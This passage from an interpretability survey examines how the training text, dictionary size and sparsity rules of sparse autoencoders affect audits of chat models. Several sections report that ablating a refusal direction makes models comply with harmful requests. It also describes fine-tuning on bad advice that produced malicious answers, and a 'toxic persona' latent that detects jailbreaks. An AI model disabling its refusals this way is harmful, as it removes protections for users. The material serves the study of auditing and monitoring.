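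He et al. changed both the model and the text. They ran 4,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, through the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and applied Llama Scope SAEs from all 32 layers. They found no significant increase in L0 or delta loss except at the last layer. At layer 15, delta loss was lower in the instruction-tuned model (0.090) than in the base model (0.162).

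He and colleagues warn that this lower figure doesn't necessarily mean a better fit, because the model's predictions in conversations may be less sensitive to errors. The same caution applies to the whole test, which relies on L0 and delta loss.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of text and model separately in six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained TopK SAEs on the base models with web text. Switching from web text to conversations raised FVU by about 5% on the base models, and then switching to the chat models added another 2% to 3%. A 5% rise would take an FVU of 0.20 to 0.21 if these figures are relative changes, or to 0.25 if they are percentage points. Qwen2.5 showed hardly any increase, which the researchers attribute to a large amount of conversation in its pretraining data.

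The usual explanation for this transfer is that the two models have nearly the same activations. Galichin and colleagues tested it on tokens where the activations clearly differ, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. Even on these tokens, the SAE's squared error on the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations, so the SAE captured part of the difference between them.

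The active latents changed a lot on these tokens. The overlap between the two models was between 0.1 and 0.5, measured as in the earlier context tests. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that further training mostly changes when the model uses its existing directions and adds few new ones. Some of the change may come from near-ties between latents, which a TopK rule can resolve either way. But if drift is common, a label based on the base model's activations may be out of date for the chat model even though the reconstruction is good.

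### The refusal direction

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), the same researchers kept the model fixed and changed the SAE's training text. They chose to study refusal because they could compare the SAE against a known refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. Removing this direction makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

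Kissane and colleagues trained two SAEs at the middle layer of the chat version of Qwen1.5 0.5B, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens. One used the Pile and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, the conversations that Goodfire used for its Llama SAE. They put both kinds of text into Qwen's chat format, with each Pile document as a user's message, so that the format's special markers alone could not explain a difference between the two SAEs.

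| Training text | Test text | L0 | Delta loss | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Conversations | 57 | 0.390 | 0.188 |
| Pile | Conversations | 75 | 0.502 | 0.246 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 0.280 | 0.192 |
| Conversations | Pile | 71 | 0.616 | 0.259 |

Each SAE does better on the kind of text it was trained on. On conversations, the Pile SAE uses about 30% more latents than the conversation SAE and leaves about 30% more variance unexplained. On the Pile, the conversation SAE's delta loss is more than twice that of the Pile SAE.

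The gap was much larger for the refusal direction. To compute this direction, the researchers took 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and subtracted the average activation at the end of the harmless ones from the average at the end of the harmful ones. They then did the same with the SAE's reconstructions:

$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat{r} = W_{dec}\,\big(\bar{f}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{f}_{\text{harmless}}\big)$$

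The decoder's constant cancels out, so $\hat{r}$ is a weighted sum of decoder directions. Each latent's weight is the difference between its average values on the two kinds of instruction. The researchers kept the $k$ latents with the largest weights, recalculated the weights to fit $r$ as closely as possible, and measured the remaining error. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to reach a lower error than the conversation SAE reached with one.

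The latents with the largest weights were also easier to interpret in the conversation SAE. Two were active at the end of harmful requests and one at the end of harmless ones. In the Pile SAE, the top latent was often active at the end of the assistant's answers, and the second was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile latent closest to the refusal direction seemed to track mentions of harm in general and was often active on words like "bomb".

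Removing a latent's direction from the model tests whether the latent affects its behaviour. On 100 harmful instructions, removing the best conversation latent's direction prevented refusals slightly more effectively than removing $r$. Removing the best Pile latent's direction was less effective. The researchers read some of the answers to check that the model still worked, but they did not measure its general abilities.

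They also trained SAEs on the base version of Qwen with the same two texts. The SAE trained on the base model with conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model with the Pile, so for refusal, the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model.

The conversation SAE's advantage doesn't seem to depend on training on refusals. An SAE trained on just 100 million tokens of users' instructions, without the answers, also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE. This makes sense because the researchers measure the direction at the end of the instruction, before the model has written anything. To learn a latent for the wording of a refusal, an SAE would probably need to train on the answers too.

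These results come from one small model, with one L1 SAE per combination of text and model. A different random start or sparsity penalty could change the numbers. The latents with the largest weights may also not be the best set, so a more careful search might need fewer than 32 Pile latents. That wouldn't improve the Pile SAE's result in the comparison of single latents, because the researchers had already searched the whole dictionary for the direction most similar to $r$. Kissane and colleagues cite similar reports of benefits from specialised training text for Llama 3 8B, biology and mathematics.

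Training text can also be too narrow. One commenter on *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* guessed that an SAE trained only on refusals would use its spare latents for niche combinations of the few concepts available. A search for refusals would then turn up many overly specific latents instead of one general one.

### How one concept can fail while the average holds

The two studies by Kissane and colleagues change different variables, so their results need not conflict. In the transfer study, every SAE was trained on the Pile, so the tests could not show what the Pile leaves out. The standard for success was an SAE trained on the chat model with Pile text, the same kind of SAE that did badly in the refusal study.

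Average fidelity also gives very little weight to rare tokens, and even less to a single concept within them. If the refusal direction accounts for 10% of the variance at one token in a thousand, missing it completely raises an SAE's FVU by only about 0.0001.

Even a test restricted to harmful requests could miss the problem, because an SAE can reconstruct a direction accurately without having a latent for it. Suppose the refusal direction has length one and is an equal mixture of 32 perpendicular decoder directions. Each has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{32}$, or about 0.18, with the refusal direction. Together they reconstruct it exactly, but each accounts for only 1/32 of its squared length, about 3%. An investigator would still see 32 latents with labels that have little to do with refusal.

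This is probably because harmful instructions are rare in the Pile. A latent reserved for them would reduce the total training error very little, so an SAE with about 32,000 latents is unlikely to learn one. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a much wider SAE might, but they did not test this.

Galichin and colleagues found a similar split in Gemma 2 2B. Their SAE, trained on the base model and web text, transferred well on average. But when they rebuilt the refusal direction from the 64 latents most specific to harmful requests in the chat model, the result had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the true direction. The 64 latents therefore captured about a quarter of the direction's squared length (0.51² ≈ 0.26).

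This partial reconstruction still had a strong effect on behaviour. Removing it from the chat model's activations reduced the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true direction did. Adding it to harmless prompts caused refusals about half the time. A web-text SAE can therefore be good enough for changing a behaviour even if it is poorly suited to finding the concept in a short list of active latents.

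### A persona learned from pretraining text

OpenAI trained an SAE on the GPT-4o base model using pretraining documents, and a concept from this SAE did transfer to chats with post-trained versions. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers chose pretraining documents because they expected the representations that matter most for generalisation to form during pretraining.

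The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Many copies then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. To find out what had changed, they recorded each latent's average value on 44 test prompts before and after the fine-tuning. From the 2.1 million latents, they took the 1,000 whose averages increased most and added each one's direction to GPT-4o's activations to see whether this caused malicious answers. They kept the ten with the strongest effects.

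The most effective latent was one the researchers call "toxic persona". In pretraining documents, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chats, it is most active on jailbreaks and on passages that users had flagged as offensive. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned copies give fewer of them.

The latent's highest value on a prompt also identifies jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt an unrestricted character. It separated them from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.96 and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUC of 0.93. The latent can also give an early sign of trouble, because it was already substantially more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the copy gave no malicious answers in the standard test.

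This latent kept a recognisable meaning despite extensive post-training, a new text format and further fine-tuning on bad advice. The refusal case may differ because pretraining text contains many villains and offensive speakers but few assistants declining harmful requests. If so, SAEs trained on web text should work for concepts that people often write about and do worse for behaviour specific to chatbots.

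The result is weak evidence of how well the other latents transfer. The researchers selected ten out of 2.1 million because they worked, and the SAE could have lacked other relevant concepts without anyone noticing. The paper also describes this as a relatively straightforward audit. The researchers already knew what misbehaviour to look for, and their fine-tuning was brief, so the model's activations should have stayed similar. They suggest that auditors may need other tools for longer training, such as crosscoders, which can learn one dictionary for the activations of two models.

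### Text that the model writes itself

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, propose training SAEs only on text that the language model generated. They note that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often learn different latents, and suspect that part of the cause is training on text that the language model handles poorly because it was absent from pretraining or is too difficult. An SAE trained on such text might learn what they call "fake features", which reflect the dataset more than the model.

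To avoid this, they generated text from each model using only its start token as the prompt. They then trained TopK SAEs on about 100 million tokens of this text, or 150 million for Llama 3.1 8B. This method needs no outside data, which is useful when a model's developer has not published the pretraining text.

They mainly measure the share of latents that two SAEs with different random starting points have in common. They pair each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximise the total cosine similarity between decoder directions. A pair counts as shared if its similarity is at least 0.7.

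For Pythia 2.8B, a base model, the share was 29% with the model's own text and between 13% and 22% with three sets of instructions and answers. It was 23% with text from the smaller Pythia 1.4B, which suggests that the match between text and model matters. But for Pythia 1.4B itself, the model's own text did no better than two of the instruction sets (all about 71%). Instruction sets also tend to be repetitive, which could explain some of the difference.

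Web text is the more important comparison because most developers would use it.

| Model | Own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.526 | 0.541 | 0.521 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.552 | 0.578 | 0.579 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.388 | 0.389 | 0.423 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.184 | 0.222 | 0.225 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.091 | 0.107 | 0.094 |

The model's own text gave a lower share of matching latents than web text in nine of the ten comparisons, though often by very little. The differences between models are far larger than those between texts. In Llama 3.1 8B, only about a tenth of the latents match with either training text, so unfamiliar text can't be the main reason for the instability. Cho and colleagues conclude that web text is varied enough to cover what these models can do, and that a larger generated dataset might do as well.

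SAEs trained on generated text did better than those trained on web text on two other measures. In five of seven models, they had a smaller share of fake features, which the paper identifies in practice as latents that are active on more than 10% of random-token samples. They also did better at classification with probes, but the four datasets cover sentiment, grammaticality and news topics, so they don't test the rare behaviour that auditors look for.

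Cho and colleagues want to remove text that is unfamiliar to the model, but auditors often need an SAE that works on such text. A model that writes from its start token will mostly produce typical documents, and will rarely write a jailbreak and then respond to it, or misspell three quarters of its words. Two SAEs trained on this generated text could learn exactly the same latents and both lack one for jailbreaks.

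The generated texts may also be narrower than the model's own distribution. For Gemma 2B, the first tokens covered only 0.4% of its 256,000-token vocabulary. The KL divergence between the distribution of first tokens in the dataset and the model's own predictions was 2.24, compared with 0.11 for Llama 3.1 8B, where 0 would be a perfect match. Variety in the first token is only a rough guide to variety in the rest of the text, and later tokens covered 93% of Gemma's vocabulary. Still, a divergence this large suggests that the Gemma sample was not very representative.

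### People's prompts and the model's own answers

Gemma Scope 2, which Google released in December 2025, combines all three sources. McDougall and colleagues first train an SAE for each base version of Gemma 3 on text from the same distribution as the model's pretraining data. For the chat version, they train this SAE further on conversations. The users' prompts come from two public datasets, OpenAssistant's OASST1 and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the corresponding Gemma model writes the answers.

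The pretraining text covers a wide range of material, and the prompts add real requests that a model would rarely invent. Gemma's own answers matter because the answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from many chatbots. An SAE trained on those answers learns how Gemma represents other models' writing, but an auditor wants to know what happens when Gemma writes. Kissane and colleagues suggested generating answers with the model itself as a possible improvement in the refusal study.

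Starting from the base model's SAE also lets users compare the two versions latent by latent and, according to McDougall and colleagues, makes training converge faster. Further training on chats had already improved the results of the first Gemma Scope's SAEs in the harmful-intent tests described earlier.

The published evaluations don't show how much the further training helps in Gemma 3. The fidelity figures use pretraining text, so they don't include the chat SAEs' error or L0 on conversations, or a comparison with the base SAEs on the same conversations. The evaluations also don't test the chat SAEs on jailbreaks. McDougall and colleagues report how interpretable the latents are in the base version of Gemma 3 1B, but not whether a latent keeps its meaning through the further training. Repeating the refusal experiment with a Gemma Scope 2 SAE before and after the training on chats would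 be informative.

The two prompt datasets also date from 2023 and consist of conversations with chatbots. They are unlikely to include many transcripts of AI agents, in which a model calls tools, reads the results and works through a task over many steps. Developers could extend the procedure to agents by running the model on realistic tasks and training the SAE on the full transcripts, including the tool outputs. Given the refusal results, adding these transcripts might help the SAE learn agent-specific latents more than retraining it on the latest version of the model with the old text would.

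SAEs trained on web text may already have some latents that are useful for reasoning transcripts. Ward and colleagues (2025), cited by Galichin and colleagues, found a direction in a base model that causes backtracking, where a model stops and reconsiders an earlier step. Training for reasoning strengthened the direction's effect. People also reconsider in writing, so an SAE could learn this concept from pretraining text. The web has fewer close equivalents of habits that exist only in agents, such as checking whether a tool call has succeeded.

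## Dividing a limited dictionary between common and rare concepts

In the refusal study, training on conversations gave the SAE latents for harmful requests but made it worse at reconstructing the Pile. In a dictionary of fixed size, a latent that represents one concept isn't available for another, so the SAE's training objective and training text determine which concepts get latents.

### What a latent is worth

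Take a concept that occurs on a share $p$ of the training tokens. Without a latent of its own, it adds $g$ to the squared error on each of these tokens. A latent for the concept removes this error but costs $c$ in sparsity penalty each time it is active. (If the penalty counts active latents, $c$ is the coefficient $\lambda$.) On all other tokens the latent is silent and changes nothing. It therefore lowers the average loss by

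$$p\,(g - c)$$

The latent is worth using when the concept appears if $g$ is larger than the sparsity cost $c$, however rare the concept is. With an unlimited dictionary, every such concept could have a latent. Frequency matters because there are only $n$ latents, and the loss is lowest when they go to the $n$ concepts with the largest values of $p(g-c)$.

| Concept | $p$ | $g$ | Value if $c = 0$ | Value if $c = 0.95$ |
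|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and weak | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.00005 |
| Rare and strong | 0.000001 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| The rare concept in text where it is 100 times as frequent | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With no sparsity penalty, a latent for the common concept reduces the training loss ten times as much as one for the rare concept, so the common concept would get the last free latent. Raising the rare concept's share of the training text a hundredfold would give that latent to the rare concept instead. A training objective that gives rare examples more weight can have a similar effect.

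Raising the sparsity penalty also reverses the order here, because it cancels most of the small reduction in error from each occurrence of the common concept but little of the large reduction from each occurrence of the rare one. A strict penalty therefore disadvantages faint concepts, which aren't necessarily rare.

The formula treats $g$ as fixed, but a latent for a particular disease reduces error less if the dictionary already has a latent for diseases in general. TopK has no penalty, so using a latent instead means losing the error reduction from the latent it displaces, which varies from token to token. Training may also fail to find the best allocation, since a latent learns mainly from tokens on which it is active and may never activate on a rare concept. Finally, $g$ measures squared error, and a concept that matters greatly to an auditor may account for very little of that error.

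### How common a concept must be

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic tested how a concept's frequency affects its coverage. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, using an L1 penalty. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

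Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. The share was about 2% in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which leaves the largest with about 12 million live latents. Some of the dead latents may only be very rare, since a latent for a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens would usually be inactive throughout such a sample.

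The researchers then looked for latents for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They estimated how common each concept was by searching for its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data. In all three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest SAE, this is roughly once in 12 million tokens.

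The formula $p(g-c)$ predicts this pattern if every concept has the same $g$ and frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the thousandth most common concept is a thousand times rarer than the most common one. The $n$ latents then go to the $n$ most common concepts, and the rarest of these has a frequency proportional to $1/n$, so a dictionary ten times as large covers concepts up to ten times rarer.

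By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs around a billion live latents. Changing the training text can be far cheaper. If a concept occurs once in 10 million tokens of web text but once in 10,000 tokens of conversation, the dictionary it needs shrinks from about 10 million latents to about 10,000. (These frequencies are invented, but the refusal results fit this pattern.)

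The Anthropic result is confounded because the SAEs' training text closely resembled Claude's. A rare concept may lack a latent because it seldom appeared in the SAE's training text or because it seldom appeared in Claude's. The refusal study changed only the SAE's training text, so it is better evidence that this text matters independently of the model's. Claude had also clearly learned some of the concepts for which its SAEs lacked latents. It could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them.

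A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Not all the additional latents in a larger dictionary represent new concepts. The smallest SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. A second latent for a common concept may reduce the training loss only slightly each time it is active, but it is active often. Other additional latents did represent new concepts, such as a group of earthquake latents found in the two larger SAEs but not the smallest.

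### Why average error understates coverage

Gao and colleagues measured how reconstruction error depends on both the number of latents $n$ and the number active per token $k$. For TopK SAEs on GPT-4, they fitted

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26\ln k \,-\, 0.017\ln n \,-\, 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085 \ln k}$$

where $L$ is the FVU. The second term is the floor that remains however large the dictionary is. Putting numbers into the formula gives:

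| Latents | FVU at $k = 32$ | FVU at $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |

At $k = 32$, making the dictionary 16 times as large lowers FVU less than allowing four times as many active latents. This is unsurprising if many of the additional latents represent rare concepts, since each is useful on very few tokens. Someone who chose an SAE by average FVU alone could easily conclude that the larger dictionary wasn't worth the compute, even if it contained a latent needed for an audit.

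Larger dictionaries also need more data. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 Small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, where $n$ is the number of latents. At the GPT-4 rate, a dictionary ten times larger needs about 4.5 times as many tokens, so the tokens per latent fall by more than half. They point out that this decline can't continue indefinitely, because each latent would eventually have almost nothing to learn from. They trained their 16-million-latent SAE on 40 billion tokens, in which a concept that occurs once per billion tokens would appear about 40 times.

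At a fixed $k$, larger language models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error. A dictionary size that works for a small open model is therefore a poor guide to the size a frontier model needs.

More latents don't always help. The 2026 study of Qwen3 models by He and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents at the same L0. On attention outputs, the larger dictionary preserved the model's predictions less reliably, and at layer 2 it explained unusually little variance. The researchers suspect that it split stable concepts into inconsistent pieces and had more feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on cases where a more specific latent activates instead. Absorption is a particular problem when searching by label, because the general latent misses cases that its label covers.

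### Sparsity rules on an unfamiliar input

The rule that limits active latents determines how a gap in the dictionary shows up. For example, an SAE with orthonormal decoder directions might receive two unfamiliar activations, one with a component of 6 along each of six directions and the other with a component of 3 along each of twelve. The table compares TopK with $k = 3$, a threshold of 5, and an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 2$, which lowers each active latent by 1.

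| Rule | Six components of 6: L0 | Squared error | Twelve components of 3: L0 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 3 | 108 | 3 | 81 |
| Threshold | 6 | 0 | 0 | 108 |
| L1 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

TopK keeps L0 at 3 while the error rises. With the threshold, L0 doubles on the first activation and falls to zero on the second, where every component is below the threshold. With L1, L0 rises on both activations because any positive value makes a latent active.

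The threshold row applies to JumpReLU, and to BatchTopK once a fixed threshold has replaced its batch rule. Keeping the batch rule after training would make a token's active latents depend on the other tokens in the batch, and a few unfamiliar tokens with large activations could leave ordinary tokens with fewer active latents.

A rise in L0 is the easiest failure to notice, because the list of active latents is visibly longer than usual. A TopK SAE returns a list of normal length even when the reconstruction is bad, so users have to compute the error to detect the failure. A fall in L0 is the most misleading failure, because it makes a badly reconstructed input look simple. An alarm based on L0 should therefore have both lower and upper limits and be combined with a check on the error.

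Gao and colleagues found that raising $k$ after training a TopK SAE reduced the reconstruction error slightly just above the training value of $k$, but made it substantially worse at higher values. Replacing TopK with a fixed threshold gave the same error when the threshold activated fewer latents than in training, and a larger error when it activated more. An unfamiliar input that raises L0 well above its training value could therefore have a long description and still be reconstructed badly.

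Training on two limits at once, using the loss at $k$ plus one eighth of the loss at $4k$, eliminated the problem but made reconstruction at $k$ slightly worse. BatchTopK may have a similar advantage, because its encoder learns from tokens with different numbers of active latents.

### Choosing L0

Developers have usually treated L0 as a trade-off between readability and fidelity, and assumed that it has no correct value. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that a low L0 also corrupts the latents.

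An example with two concepts in perpendicular directions shows why. Suppose concept 1 occurs sometimes alone, as (1, 0), and sometimes with concept 2, as (1, 1), and the SAE can use only one latent per token. A dictionary with the true directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) has a squared error of 1 whenever both concepts occur. A dictionary with (1, 0) and the blend (0.71, 0.71) has no error, so training favours the blend. If a new text contains concept 2 alone, as (0, 1), this dictionary's closest reconstruction with one latent is (0.5, 0.5), which wrongly includes concept 1 at half strength.

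Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial data with 50 concepts, of which 11 were active on average. SAEs with an L0 of 11 learned the true directions. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed concepts together, while at 18 many latents were still correct. The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit. In a smaller test with five concepts, an SAE initialised at the true directions moved away from them during training, even though its L0 was only slightly too low (1.8 instead of 2).

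The mixtures follow correlations in the training data. Latents blend concepts that often occur together, and subtract one concept from another when the two rarely occur together. In the paper's example, a latent for French poetry could contain a negative component of Harry Potter. This would be harmless on most text, but the latent would activate too weakly on a French poem about Harry Potter. Setting L0 too low is therefore especially risky for new kinds of text, where these correlations may not hold. It is also a plausible cause of the failures described earlier on new combinations of concepts.

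For real models, nobody knows the correct L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, because latents that mix in the same concepts have more similar directions. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probes that used only a few latents also worked best near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

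The estimate requires training SAEs at many values of L0, and in Gemma the similarity was nearly flat over a wide range above 200. The researchers recommend the estimate mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low. They also found signs that the same L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU did better than BatchTopK at high L0, perhaps because its thresholds differ between latents.

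The right L0 also depends on dictionary size. In a version of the artificial data where the SAE had only 25 latents for the 50 concepts, the best L0 was about 7.6 instead of 11. Developers who enlarge a dictionary to cover rare concepts should therefore probably raise L0 too. The same reasoning suggests that a value tuned on short web text will be too low for long conversations if their activations contain more concepts. (When training changes L0 gradually, it is safer to start too high. In the artificial data, SAEs that started at 20 and ended at 11 learned the true directions, and those that started at 2 never fully recovered.)

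Gao and colleagues found that a higher L0 made latents match known concepts better but made them harder to explain by simple patterns of tokens. In GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 entries, the match with known concepts got worse at an L0 of 512.

McDougall and colleagues published curves of fidelity against L0 for Gemma 3 1B. Higher L0 and wider dictionaries both improved fidelity, with no significant effect on how well a language model could explain the latents. The largest L0 target in the collection is 150, which is below the 200 estimated for Gemma 2 2B, though the models differ. Such curves measure fidelity at a given L0 on familiar text, but they can't establish whether the latents are correct, because at a low L0 a correct dictionary would have lower fidelity than one whose latents mix concepts.

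Gemma Scope 2 also changes the sparsity cost itself. For a target $L^*$, its penalty is

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^*}\big(\lVert f(x)\rVert_0 - L^*\big)^2$$

where $\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$ is the number of active latents. With a target of 50, activating a 61st latent raises the penalty by $0.84\lambda$, but activating a 41st lowers it by $0.76\lambda$. If training applies the formula to each token as written, $c$ is negative below the target, and even a latent that saves almost nothing is worth using on a simple token. The penalty has no effect after training, so L0 can still move on unfamiliar text. A second penalty discourages very common latents, and an aggressive version of it eliminated all those active on more than 10% of tokens.

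### Training on a single domain

If common concepts crowd out rare ones, it could help to train an SAE only on text from one field, where that field's concepts are common. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) did this for medicine in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. They trained JumpReLU SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B on about 195,000 medical questions and answers (49 million tokens) and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size.

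On medical text, the specialised SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance at every L0 and did less damage to the model's predictions. A linear map could also predict less of their error, which suggests, by the reasoning of Engels and colleagues, that the SAEs missed fewer concepts.

The medical SAEs' latents were also more specific. Some responded to infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations or the hair cells of the inner ear. On the same text, latents from a Gemma Scope SAE responded to the word "often", the articles "a" and "an", or forms of the verb "use". These examples were selected, but automated scores also favoured the medical SAEs.

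Part of the medical SAEs' advantage may come from the dataset. The paper describes no separate test set, and its largest dictionary has about a million latents, or one for every 47 training tokens. Some latents could therefore fit individual exam questions. The researchers also put all the examples into a uniform format, which only the medical SAEs learned, not Gemma Scope's. A test on clinical notes or patient conversations would show how much of the gain holds for medicine in general.

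O'Neill and colleagues report no results outside medicine, so it is unknown how much specialising hurt their SAE's performance on other text. The refusal study suggests the drop could be substantial, since the SAE trained on conversations did clearly worse on the Pile. Medical exam questions are narrower than a million conversations, so the drop on general text would probably be larger for the medical SAE.

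One compromise is to mix some general text into the medical training text, which by the frequency rule divides the dictionary between general and medical concepts in roughly the same proportions as the text. If 90% of the text is medical and 10% is general, a concept found only in general text appears a tenth as often as it would in general text alone. An SAE with a million latents would then cover general concepts about as well as an SAE with 100,000 latents trained only on general text, and medical concepts about as well as one with 900,000 trained only on medical text. This underestimates the coverage of both, because the two kinds of text share many concepts, such as those for grammar, and one latent can serve both.

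O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the field should question general-purpose SAEs. Their argument is good for people who know in advance what kind of text they will study. It is weaker for auditors, because a medical chatbot can also receive jailbreaks, and an SAE trained on exam questions has had little chance to learn about them. Another option is to add medical latents to a general SAE, which would keep its existing dictionary.

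## Training objectives meant to make latents more robust

A dictionary's latent for a concept may be inactive on some instances of that concept. The ordinary loss can reward this because it measures only reconstruction error and sparsity. Researchers have tried to fix this by changing the loss, the encoder or the activations used in training. Of these changes, they have compared only token masking with its own baseline using probes in new domains. The evidence for the others comes mostly from tests that don't isolate the effect of a shift in the text.

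### Why one specific latent is cheaper than two general ones

Suppose the activation at a word contains two concepts. Words that start with S have the component (1, 0), and the meaning "short" adds (0, 1). The word "short" then has the activation (1, 1), and other S words have (1, 0). An SAE with two latents can reconstruct both exactly in two ways:

| Dictionary | Active on other S words | Active on "short" | L1 penalty on "short" |
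|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | First latent | Both latents | 2λ |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | First latent | Second latent only | 1.41λ |

The second dictionary has the lower loss, although its "starts with S" latent does not activate on a word that starts with S. A penalty of λ per active latent favours it even more, because its penalty is λ and the first dictionary's is 2λ. TopK has no such penalty, but it fixes the number of active latents, so the latent that the second dictionary saves can reduce the error elsewhere in the activation.

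Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this failure feature absorption. They reproduced it with artificial activations made from four concepts in perpendicular directions. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. The researchers then made one concept, present in 5% of activations, occur only with a more common one. The common concept's latent stopped activating whenever the rarer concept was present, and the rarer concept's latent took on both directions. The other two latents were unaffected.

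This can happen even when the SAE has enough active latents to represent every concept separately, so it differs from the mixing that an overly low L0 causes.

### The latent that missed "short"

The same thing happens in real SAEs. In a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seems to track words starting with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. The latent does not activate on "short", but a latent for variants of that word does.

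The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a probe for starting with S, about a fifth of the general latent's. But its value on "short" is about five times the general latent's usual value, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction. Setting it to zero reduced the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent did. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the S component from the latent's direction before setting it to zero. The reconstruction therefore contains the information that "short" starts with S, but the general latent doesn't show it.

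Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general latents are completely inactive and a single other latent has by far the largest effect. First-letter latents gave few false alarms but many misses at low L0, and the reverse at high L0. An auditor searching for rare behaviour usually has more reason to worry about misses than about false alarms.

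Absorption occurs on the SAE's training text too, but it can be much more damaging in a new domain. Suppose a general latent fires on requests for dangerous information, except those about explosives, which a more specific latent has absorbed. If requests about explosives make up 5% of dangerous requests in the training text, the general latent detects the other 95%. In a domain where they make up 60%, it detects only 40%, even though the SAE encodes each request the same way.

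Absorption can also make the general latent miss inputs similar to the absorbed ones. The general latent in the example above could have encoder weights (1, −1) so that it is inactive on "short" but active on other S words. A new S word with some of the meaning of "short", such as "stubby", might have the activation (1, 0.6). The latent's value would then be 0.4, and a threshold of 0.5 would set it to zero. An S word unrelated in meaning to "short" would still get the full value of 1, so absorption shouldn't cause misses on every new S word.

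Absorption is a plausible explanation for some failures in new domains, but the probe failures described earlier could have other causes. A probe on several latents can also compensate for absorption by including the specific latents, provided its training examples contain the relevant cases. None of the studies discussed here varies how common the absorbed cases are and measures the general latent's misses, which would provide the best evidence.

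### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, add a cost for leaving a general latent inactive. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, arrange the latents in an order and require several groups, each containing all the previous ones, to reconstruct the activation on their own. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the main part of the loss is

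$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of group sizes. Suppose the "starts with S" latent forms the first group and adding the "short" latent gives the second. If both latents are active on "short", the first group returns (1, 0), with a squared error of 1, and the second has no error. If the "short" latent absorbs the S direction, the first group returns (0, 0), with an error of 2. Absorption still saves an active latent, but it now adds 1 to the reconstruction loss.

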